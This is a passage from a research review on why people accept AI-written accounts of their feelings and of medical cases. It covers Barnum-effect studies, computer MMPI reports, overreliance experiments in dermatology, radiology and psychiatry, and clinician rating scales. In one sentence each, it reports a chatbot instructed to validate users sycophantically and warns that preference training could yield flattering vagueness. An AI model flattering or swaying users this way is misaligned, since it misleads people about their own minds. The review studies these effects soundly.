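In their review, Dickson and Kelly found that people accept a description more readily when it is favourable, and usually also when the researcher says it was written for them in particular. A language model's account of a person's own data or messages has the second advantage because it is written for that person. Two studies compared computer printouts with handwritten profiles and found no significant difference in acceptance, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in computers. Dickson and Kelly also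 warn that clinicians may learn from clients' praise to write vague interpretations. Training a language model on readers' preferences could have the same result.

People can spot generic text if the question prompts them to look for it. In one experiment in the review, students rated a general description as accurate but did not think it described them in particular. In another, they rated Barnum statements as more accurate than genuine test feedback but less specific to them. If an app asks users only "Was this accurate?", Barnum statements will therefore tend to score higher than specific ones.

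### Personality reports written by computer

Psychologists faced a version of today's problem when computers began to write personality reports. *Assessment of Validity In Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (Moreland, 1991) traces the practice to the Mayo Clinic, where psychologists and psychiatrists began work on it in the late 1950s. Patients answered the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about symptoms and personality, on machine-readable cards. The computer scored the answers and printed matching statements from a library of 62. Later systems produced flowing prose, and one, the Caldwell Report, drew on more than 30,000 sentences. The drug company Roche set up a mail-in service in 1965 that ran for 17 years, and about a quarter of eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States used it.

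The reports looked like the work of an expert. Moreland counted only two commercial systems that used statistics to determine which sentences went with which scores. In the others, a psychologist wrote the rules, relying partly on experience.

By the 1980s, many psychologists were objecting that companies sold these reports without evidence that they were true. Matarazzo (1986), in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations*, saw considerable potential in them but argued that they had not yet passed even the most basic scientific tests of validity. Until they did, he wanted only trained clinicians to use them, and only as tools. He subtitled the paper "Unvalidated Plus All Mean and No Sigma". Sigma is the statistical symbol for how much individuals vary, so he presumably meant that the reports described an average patient.

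Much of the publishers' evidence consisted of satisfaction ratings from clinicians who knew the patients. In one large study, the developer told the raters to count a paragraph as accurate if they had no information about it. Moreland, who worked for a test-scoring firm, also describes a dissertation by Chase that compared three commercial services. Clinicians thought highly of the reports from Roche and Caldwell, praising Caldwell's prose, and poorly of Behaviordyne's, complaining about their clumsy English. But when Chase compared the reports with ratings by psychologists who had treated the patients or studied their histories, Behaviordyne's matched best. Chase used only three test profiles, so the reversal may not generalise, but it is an early sign that readers can mistake good writing for accuracy.

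### A person's own report or somebody else's

Moreland quotes the psychologist James Butcher, who compared satisfaction studies to a policeman who shows a witness a single photograph and asks whether this is the culprit. A proper identification needs a line-up. For psychological reports, the equivalent is a bogus-report control, in which the rater also judges a report about somebody else:

information about the individual = share accepted in the person's own report − share accepted in another person's report

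Forer's students accepted 78% of their statements, but the difference was zero by design, because everyone's report was the same.

Moreland and Onstad applied this control to MMPI reports. Seven psychologists and a psychiatrist judged 86 pairs of reports on patients. One report in each pair was based on the patient's own answers and the other on a similar profile that was not the patient's. The raters believed one of the two was "experimental" but didn't know which. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which the raters called each section accurate.

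| Section of the report | Patient's own profile | Similar profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test answers | 90 | 79 | 11 |
| Symptoms | 74 | 43 | 31 |
| Relations with other people | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| Stability of behaviour | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Diagnosis | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| Treatment | 76 | 53 | 23 |

The genuine reports averaged 82% accuracy across the six sections, and the control reports, which described a different patient, averaged 60%. Without the control, a publisher could have advertised the 82% without customers knowing how much of it another patient's report could match. The section on stability of behaviour tied for the highest accuracy but gave comparatively little information about the individual, less than the lower-scoring sections on symptoms and diagnosis.

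A later study is more favourable to the reports. Williams and Weed (2004), in *Relative User Ratings Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, had 41 clinicians rate 257 reports from eight commercial programs. Some were genuine reports on the clinicians' clients, and others were based on the most typical test profile at each clinician's workplace. Clinicians rated the genuine reports substantially higher for all eight programs, and perceived accuracy was one of the two ratings that best distinguished them from the typical reports. At least by then, the reports contained information about individuals that clinicians who knew the clients could recognise.

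People may be poor at judging whether a description of their own personality is accurate. In *Computer assessment of personality*, Standing and Keays (1986) asked 64 people which of 66 personality traits they had. Three weeks later, they showed each person either their own list of traits, someone else's list, or a computer-written profile based on one of those lists. People rated descriptions of someone else as highly as their own, and they could not reliably tell their own earlier answers from a stranger's. Turning the list into prose made no difference to the ratings. However, if each of the four conditions had a separate group of 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

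Other students did better in research that Dickson and Kelly describe, in which they had to choose between their real personality profile and one with every score reversed. Final-year and graduate students reliably picked the right one. Second-year students did so in one experiment but not in another, which had a small sample, and they knew their intellectual strengths better than their personal characteristics. It is also much easier to tell a real profile from its reverse than from a similar one.

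The same control is harder to use with a language model's explanations, because they often repeat facts the person supplied. A woman who has written about her sister's wedding will recognise the report that mentions it, even if all its claims about her feelings are wrong. The other person's report would need the same kinds of detail, or the raters would have to judge the psychological claims separately from these facts.

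### When the description changes the answer

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018) showed that a text can change readers' view of themselves, which this report has so far treated as a fixed standard for judging the text. They first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents expected such systems to measure their emotional experience objectively.

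The team then ran an experiment with 64 people using skin conductance, which rises with sweat gland activity. People can sweat from excitement as well as anxiety, so a reading can be interpreted in more than one way. The feedback presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation. This framing significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. They described testing the system's output, yet they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

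The result shows a change in how people judged their own feelings, but it doesn't establish which framing was closer to the truth. The feedback may have changed what people felt, which word they chose for it, or what they were willing to tell a researcher. The feedback was also just a short phrase. A full paragraph with reasons might be more persuasive, or it might give the reader more to disagree with.

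Such a shift can also happen without a sensor. Dickson and Kelly cite a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those who read the "high" version then rated themselves higher on these qualities in a personality questionnaire.

Anyone who checks an explanation by asking the person afterwards has to allow for this. Suppose a man would privately rate his stress at 3 out of 10. A system tells him it is 7, and the feedback moves him a quarter of the way towards that figure, to 4. The gap between his rating and the system's shrinks from four points to three, so the system looks more accurate. In general,

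gap after reading = (1 − w) × gap before reading

where w is the fraction of the distance the reader moves. If he accepts the system's figure completely, w is 1 and the system appears perfect, however wrong it was. Self-report has other weaknesses as a criterion, but this one is avoidable, because the researcher can ask before showing the feedback.

### Good news and reasons

A more recent experiment suggests that a reading feels more convincing when it is positive. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) had 238 people complete questionnaires on astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received positive predictions and half received negative ones. Participants rated the positive predictions as significantly more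 valid, personalised, reliable and useful.

People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and a reflective style of thinking made no significant difference. However, the predictions were about money, and participants could not check them against the future while rating them. People might be quicker to reject a cheerful account of their current mood when they feel wretched, because they can compare it with what they feel.

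In a 2026 classroom study, Kim and Park examined whether it helps to explain inferences about students' emotions. During a 90-minute session, 78 undergraduates took a quiz, wrote a short reflection and analysed some data. They received feedback that either inferred their emotion and explained the inference, inferred it without an explanation, or deliberately made no inference. Kim and Park used a Wizard-of-Oz procedure, in which researchers simulate an automatic system. The students then rated the feedback on six seven-point scales, including perceived accuracy, emotional comfort and trust.

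Feedback that inferred an emotion and explained the inference scored highest on all six scales, feedback with no inference came second, and feedback with an unexplained inference came last. Kim and Park conclude that declining to infer an emotion is legitimate when a system can't explain its claim properly. That seems right, and it should reassure developers who fear that users will dislike restraint. But the top score for explained inferences should worry anyone who relies on users' ratings, because all six scales record students' impressions, and a wrong inference with a good explanation could score as well as a correct one.

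The perceived-accuracy scale is hard to interpret. Students rated feedback that made no claim about their emotions as more accurate than feedback that made such a claim without explaining it. Feedback that doesn't mention emotions can't be right or wrong about them, so the scale probably reflected some general approval of the system.

### People who reject the reading

People do not always accept what they are told about their feelings. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, asked people to use an emotion-recognition tool in their daily lives for about a week. Each time, participants photographed their face and surroundings and described how they felt. After they had done this, a web form showed them how the software, Morphcast, had classified their expression, and they rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. In interviews afterwards,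 they criticised the whole idea of such tools, suggested reasons for the errors and described ways the software repeatedly misclassified them.

The researchers designed the form to provoke critical reflection, so some was to be expected. Still, two features of the procedure probably help anyone notice errors. Participants committed to a description before they saw the label, and they saw many labels. They might take one odd label for an insight, but would suspect a fault if the same label appeared day after day.

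In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), researchers showed people an analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Of that group, 58.3% appreciated the system and the idea of monitoring emotions, but participants also reported that the analysis didn't match their feelings. These reactions are compatible because an inaccurate analysis can still prompt useful reflection. It may also be right about how a message sounds to others while being wrong about what the writer felt.

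*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, reports that people who were certain how they felt trusted themselves over the watch, though readings that suggested a worse state still worried some of them. More positive readings made some users feel better, but a few felt that the watch was dismissing their negative emotions. If certainty does protect people, those who ask a language model to explain their feelings may be especially easy to sway, since many will ask because they are unsure.

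### Readings written by language models

Forer copied his text from a book, Hollis and colleagues attached short phrases to a sensor reading, and Kim and Park simulated their system, so none of these studies tested text written by a language model. Some evidence about such text comes from fortune-telling. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 posts from the social media platforms Rednote and Weibo. About 61% were positive about the practice, 17% neutral and 6% negative. Positive posts often praised the accuracy of a reading, though the category also included jokes about models putting human fortune-tellers out of work.

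These figures describe only the people who post, and people have more reason to post about a reading that seemed uncannily right than about a dull one. Suppose 1,000 people try it and 300 find the result accurate. If 10% of those 300 post about it but only 2% of the other 700 do, there will be 30 favourable posts and 14 unfavourable ones. About 68% of posts would then be favourable, although only 30% of users were convinced. The search method may have added to the imbalance, because on Rednote the researchers collected the top 200 results for each set of keywords. The posts in the final sample averaged 620 likes.

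Comments take less effort than posts, so they may come from a wider group of people. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) analysed 23,340 comments on 232 posts from Rednote (Xiaohongshu), where most users are young women. Among commenters who took a clear position, most leaned towards believing the readings. They often justified this by pointing to matches with their own past, which people experiencing the Barnum effect would also see.

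Some more careful users repeated the question or compared several models' answers. This is a better check than any available to Forer's students, but it tests consistency rather than accuracy. Two models may give the same reading of a birth chart because both have learned the same astrological conventions.

So there is evidence that many people find language models' readings of them accurate, but not of what share of users do or how often the readings are right. There is less evidence on whether the readings change how people judge themselves. Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 users, who said that readings rarely changed their beliefs or decisions, although some reported subtle shifts in mindset. But people may not be able to report accurately how much they have been persuaded. Three weeks after Forer revealed his trick, he asked 32 of his students to recall their ratings. Sixteen had given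 the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered a rating that high.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined people's relationships with AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners. It uses "emotional deference" to mean relying on the chatbot to interpret feelings, relationships or other people's behaviour. This deference appeared alongside signs of harm, such as dependency or sadness, 20 times. Users who repeatedly asked the chatbot to interpret or validate their feelings sometimes expressed doubt about their own judgement.

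That association is worrying, but the doubt may have come first, since people who distrust their own judgement have more reason to ask. The count of 20 also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people deferred and came to no harm. It doesn't separate the effect of inaccurate interpretations from the effect of relying on any interpretation, because even a correct one could leave somebody less confident in working out their feelings alone. An experiment could separate these effects, but the researchers would have to give some people false accounts of their own minds. Forer's class laughed when he revealed his trick, but people who were already distressed might take it badly.

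## Experiments on people who use AI explanations to judge a case

Researchers can more safely study the effects of false explanations when the reader is judging somebody else's case. The case can be a photograph of a mole or an invented patient. The researchers know the right answer, and nobody's treatment depends on the reader's decision. Most of these experiments concern physical illness or general knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence about psychological explanations. But they measure what people do with an explanation as well as how much they like it.

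### How to measure overreliance

Overreliance means following an AI output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Researchers test whether explanations cause overreliance by randomly assigning people to see either the AI's prediction alone or the same prediction with an explanation. They score people's decisions separately for cases where the prediction is right and cases where it is wrong.

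In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious assistant called Theta suggested answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when Theta gave no links to sources.

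| | Theta's answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Theta is right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Theta is wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Average | 44.5% | 47.7% |

The explanations raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, although people did worse whenever Theta was wrong. The average also depends on how often the AI is right. If q is the share of questions on which Theta is right, then

change in average accuracy = q × 11.0 − (1 − q) × 4.6

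The gain would be almost eight points if Theta were right 80% of the time, and there would still be a small gain if it were wrong on two questions out of three. An evaluator who reported only the average could therefore call these explanations a success even when they accompanied very poor advice.

Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale for how well Theta justified its answer, they gave explanations of right answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers an average of 5.51.

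People can give the same wrong answer as an AI without having followed it. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants would probably have made Theta's mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by generating a diagnosis in every consultation but hiding it from some physicians. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations if they could see it and in 40.4% if they could not. The difference of 16.5 percentage points is a better estimate of overreliance than 56.9%, but it was not statistically significant.

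*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that long answers are also harder to score than single predictions. A reader might reject the label "depressed" but believe the accompanying claim that a patient is avoiding her family, and a study that scored only the label would record no overreliance.

### Skin disease

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with nearly 800 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. A preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives more detail. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mole in each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI judged ten of the 12 correctly. Another 153 participants, all primary care physicians, had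 up to three guesses to name the disease in each of 12 photographs. On their task, the AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Each participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence in one of four forms: alone, with a heatmap of the important parts of the image, with similar images, or with a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much each form changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

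| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. It looks best on average because the AI was right in five out of six cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would make lay people less accurate than they were alone if the AI was right in fewer than 61% of cases.

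According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V misled people by interpreting ambiguous features to fit the prediction, though it rarely described features that were not in the photograph. For one harmless but irregular mole, it pointed out that the two halves did not match and treated this as a sign of melanoma. An explanation of a person can fail in the same way, as with the actor whose real tears led to a false claim that he was grieving.

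In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This resembles the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague descriptions of themselves, though here they were judging a photograph. In the preprint, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. "Poor" could mean inaccurate or uninformative, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness.

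Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

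The physicians' accuracy is weak evidence that they resisted wrong advice. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times, so the accuracy figures would not show the switch.

The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which supports the idea that experience protects people. But the preprint's measure of deference is crude, because it counts people as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. On the lay task, which had two such cases, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would count as deferential a quarter of the time. People who know less will also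 tend to count as deferential, whether or not they follow the AI.

### Radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

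Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard answer. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point advantage runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists recognise and reject the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list, but about as often with the step-by-step version (30.4%) as with the standard answer (30.6%).

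Part of the advantage may come from the step-by-step advice being right slightly more often. Its diagnosis was right for 16 of the 20 patients, compared with 15 for the standard format, and that one extra patient could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom the three formats were all right or all wrong, but accuracy on those cases was already about 90% or higher with every format, which left little room for a difference.

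The standard answer sometimes included a brief reason with the diagnosis and averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step version averaged 189. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the advice, the time taken and the length of the radiologists' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, the radiologists followed 94.0% of step-by-step answers and 81.2% of standard ones. Following these answers improves accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that they were checking the reasoning closely.

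### Why the two experiments differ

In both experiments, fuller written explanations made at least some readers more likely to follow correct advice, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. The explanations also made lay people, but not radiologists, more likely to follow wrong advice.

Expertise is the best-supported reason for this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Explanations can also help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse.

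Experts can be misled too. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. A mistaken claim that someone is depressed could similarly influence which questions a clinician asks next and how they interpret the answers.

The list of five also led radiologists to follow far more wrong diagnoses than the other formats did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. In the dermatology preprint, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound more confident. More tentative explanations might have misled fewer people.

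Timing could also contribute. In the dermatology study, people deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI reports that this happened even among physicians, especially with written explanations. But the preprint found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones had little effect. These findings are compatible because advice probably has more influence before the reader has formed an opinion, which helps when the advice is right. The radiology experiment did not vary the timing, so it can't show how much timing matters.

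Radiologists may also be better at checking an explanation against the image. If the AI mentions a mass in the right eye, a radiologist can look for it on the scan. A layperson can see that a mole's edge is uneven but may not know how uneven a harmless mole can be. This is plausible, but the radiologists were willing to follow correct diagnoses that came with wrong explanations, which counts against it.

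Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence that giving people something to check helps. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links to sources reduced agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta gave both an explanation and links, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation seems to have undone much of the benefit. People also relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, one explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

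### Choosing an antidepressant

Psychiatric decisions offer a closer comparison. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients, taking into account details such as other illnesses and earlier failed treatments. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Each clinician judged 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong.

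The explanations took three forms. One listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the recommendation. Another gave prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The third, a placebo, said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The placebo matters because any explanation, whatever it contains, may reassure a reader.

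| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, placebo explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong, prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong, features of the patient | 0.262 |

Correct recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, but wrong ones made them worse. Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient's features, and this was the only explanation type with a statistically significant drop from the unaided score. The study did not establish that the list was worse than no explanation, because the differences between explanation types were small.

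Clinicians were about as confident in their choices after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with no advice (3.67), so their confidence would have been a poor sign that the advice had led to a worse choice.

Clinicians who ignored the system did not necessarily choose better. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all, but greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores. People who rarely follow recommendations may distrust all advice, including good advice.

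The experiment suggests that psychiatrists do not always catch an AI's errors, even in their own field. However, the AI's explanations were short lists and rules, and the psychiatrists were choosing a drug, not judging what the patient felt. A fluent paragraph about the patient's inner life might be more persuasive, or it might give a psychiatrist more details to question.

### Length, tone and warnings

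Longer explanations can raise confidence without helping people judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In one experiment, 179 participants saw long explanations, short ones or just a statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

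People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only a statement of certainty, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.50 if people were guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of certainty alone.

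The wording of uncertainty had a more useful effect. People were less confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, participants were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. This method depends on the model's probability being a good guide to the truth, but the probability from an emotion system trained on film-clip labels may only indicate how likely a label is, not whether it correctly describes the person's emotion.

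An understanding tone can also make advice more influential. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had 462 working adults compare population sizes. After each answer, an AI recommended the option the participant had not chosen. Some received a plain recommendation, while others received one that acknowledged their reasoning and called their first answer understandable.

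People abandoned a right answer more often with the understanding version (32.3% versus 24.2%), and they also corrected a wrong one more often (39.4% versus 26.3%). That version was also somewhat more elaborate, so tone may not explain the whole effect. An understanding tone is no evidence that an answer about population figures is correct. The tone could be even more persuasive in an account of somebody's feelings, where readers may take warmth as a sign of insight.

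Developers could try to counter these effects by telling users about a model's limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin images. Participants saw scores and heatmaps but no written explanation. One of five introductions showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the AI's output.

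This was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The set of images people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did, and their trust did not steadily become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study measured trust, and people can report less trust in a system while still following it.

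In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A notice saying that an emotional assessment "may be inaccurate" could fail in the same way.

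### From images to feelings

The danger found among lay people probably also applies to psychological explanations, because readers who can't judge a claim independently have little choice but to judge how reasonable it sounds. The size of the effect is much harder to predict.

Readers can check less of a psychological explanation, since a video can show that a man is crying but not that he is grieving. An accurate description of his tears could even make a false claim about his brother more believable. Links to sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study, but often no source could establish why a person feels low.

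On the other hand, most people have far more practice at reading other people than at inspecting moles. They may therefore trust their own impressions more and resist accounts that contradict them, both false ones and true ones, since outsiders are often wrong about what others feel. The reader's mood might also matter. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), 80% of people made to feel fearful agreed with a wrong explanation, compared with 44% of those made to feel happy, but the overall effect of emotion was not statistically significant.

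Clinical expertise may offer less protection against inaccurate explanations of psychological states than it does against inaccurate explanations in radiology. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, clinicians often disagreed with a senior panel about the signs in a filmed interview. A clinician who is unsure whether a sign is present has less reason to reject an explanation that mentions it.

It is also harder to decide which advice is wrong. An experiment that takes its right answers from film-clip labels may count readers as overreliant when they believe a true account of a viewer's unusual reaction. Measuring a single decision also misses some of what can go wrong. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* counts delays in seeking qualified care as part of the risk of overreliance, and an account that merely reassures the reader could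 lead to such a delay.

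## Studies in which clinicians and other experts rate the explanations

Measuring readers' decisions takes many readers and a set of cases with known answers. Having a few experts score a model's explanations is easier. Ma and colleagues listed the lack of such an evaluation among the limitations of E²-LLM, but other teams have been collecting expert ratings since at least 2023. Most of the scores are high. Their meaning depends on which explanations the experts saw, what the experts already knew about the person, and how the scale defined a good explanation.

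### The scales

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT and an older model, InstructGPT-3, judge whether the writers of social media posts were suffering from depression or stress, and explain each answer. Three PhD students scored every explanation from 0 to 3 for fluency, reliability and completeness, and gave it an overall score. A "domain expert" then checked the scores. The domain experts who helped design the scale were PhD students in quantitative psychology, which deals with measurement and statistics rather than treating patients.

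Later that year, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentalLaMA*, replaced two of the criteria with consistency and professionality. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MentalGLM Series*, used the revised scale for posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the text coherent and easy to read? | Incoherent, with many errors | Fluent and free of errors |
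| Reliability | Do sound facts and reasoning from the post support the prediction? | Unreliable, for example with invented symptoms | Completely reliable |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything relevant in the post? | Leaves out significant information | Covers everything |
| Consistency | Does it make a coherent case for the predicted label? | Contradicts the label | Supports the label and reads perfectly |
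| Professionality | Does it cite the symptoms that matter most to a psychologist? | No evidence, or a critical symptom missing | All the relevant evidence in the post |

Of the criteria, reliability comes closest to measuring whether an explanation is grounded. None of them measures whether the explanation is true of the writer, because the raters knew the writers only through their posts.

A false explanation can even score well on consistency. In one dataset that Yang, Xie and colleagues used, a post about how soon a pregnancy test works was labelled "PTSD". ChatGPT was given both the post and the label, and replied that the label was wrong. A skilful argument that the writer had PTSD would have fitted the definition of consistency better. The team had experts check such disagreements and correct them where necessary.

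Professionality relies on a list of depression symptoms from the PHQ-9 questionnaire, ranked by how critical the PhD students considered them. The list suits posts about depression, but not some of the study's other tasks, such as identifying the cause of somebody's stress.

Three PhD students in quantitative psychology used this scale to rate 200 explanations by ChatGPT and 200 by the team's own model, MentaLLaMA. MentaLLaMA averaged more than 2.2 on every criterion. It scored about the same as ChatGPT on consistency and reliability but clearly lower on professionality. In Zhai and colleagues' study, two psychology experts rated 100 explanations by the team's model, MentalGLM. It averaged 2.73 for consistency, 2.57 for reliability and 1.92 for professionality. The experts were more satisfied with how well the explanations supported their labels than with the psychological evidence in them.

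The three teams also calculated the overall score differently. Suppose an explanation reads perfectly and mentions everything important in the post, but invents a symptom, so that it scores 0 for reliability and 3 for everything else. Yang, Xie and colleagues would give it 0 overall, because under their rule any explanation with poor reliability scores 0. Zhai and colleagues take a plain average, which gives 2. Under the original rule from Yang, Ji and colleagues, it fits the descriptions of both 1 ("fair") and 2 ("good"). Only explanations that fail on all three criteria score 0 under that rule, so a fluent explanation can't be rated poor overall, even if its content is false.

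### Rating only the correct predictions

Yang, Ji and colleagues selected 121 posts that both models had classified correctly, to compare the explanations fairly. ChatGPT's explanations averaged almost 3 for fluency, more than 2.7 for reliability and more than 2.5 for completeness.

The team then added 42 posts that ChatGPT had classified wrongly. Average completeness fell below 2, and more than half of the explanations scored below 1 for reliability. Fluency hardly changed, so readers would not have noticed the drop from the quality of the writing. A study limited to correct predictions would also have missed it.

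Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, did limit their ratings in this way. They used the records of 390 patients taking an antidepressant at a South Korean hospital, including symptom scores, blood tests and whether the patient had improved after two weeks. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet these records and a summary of earlier research. The model predicted whether each patient would be in remission at 12 weeks and gave its reasons in five sentences. If it predicted no remission, it added five sentences on treatment.

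A psychiatrist with more than ten years' experience and two psychiatry residents rated the model's text for the 256 patients it was right about, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Psychiatrist | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the prediction | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Medical correctness | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Specificity | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Helpfulness | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
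| Human likeness | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The doctors did not rate the other 134 rationales. In 94 of these, the model had wrongly predicted that the patient would be in remission at 12 weeks. In the other 40, it had made the opposite mistake. The model predicted remission for 196 patients in total, so the ratings leave out almost half of its rationales for predicting remission.

The effect on the average depends on how the doctors would have scored the missing rationales:

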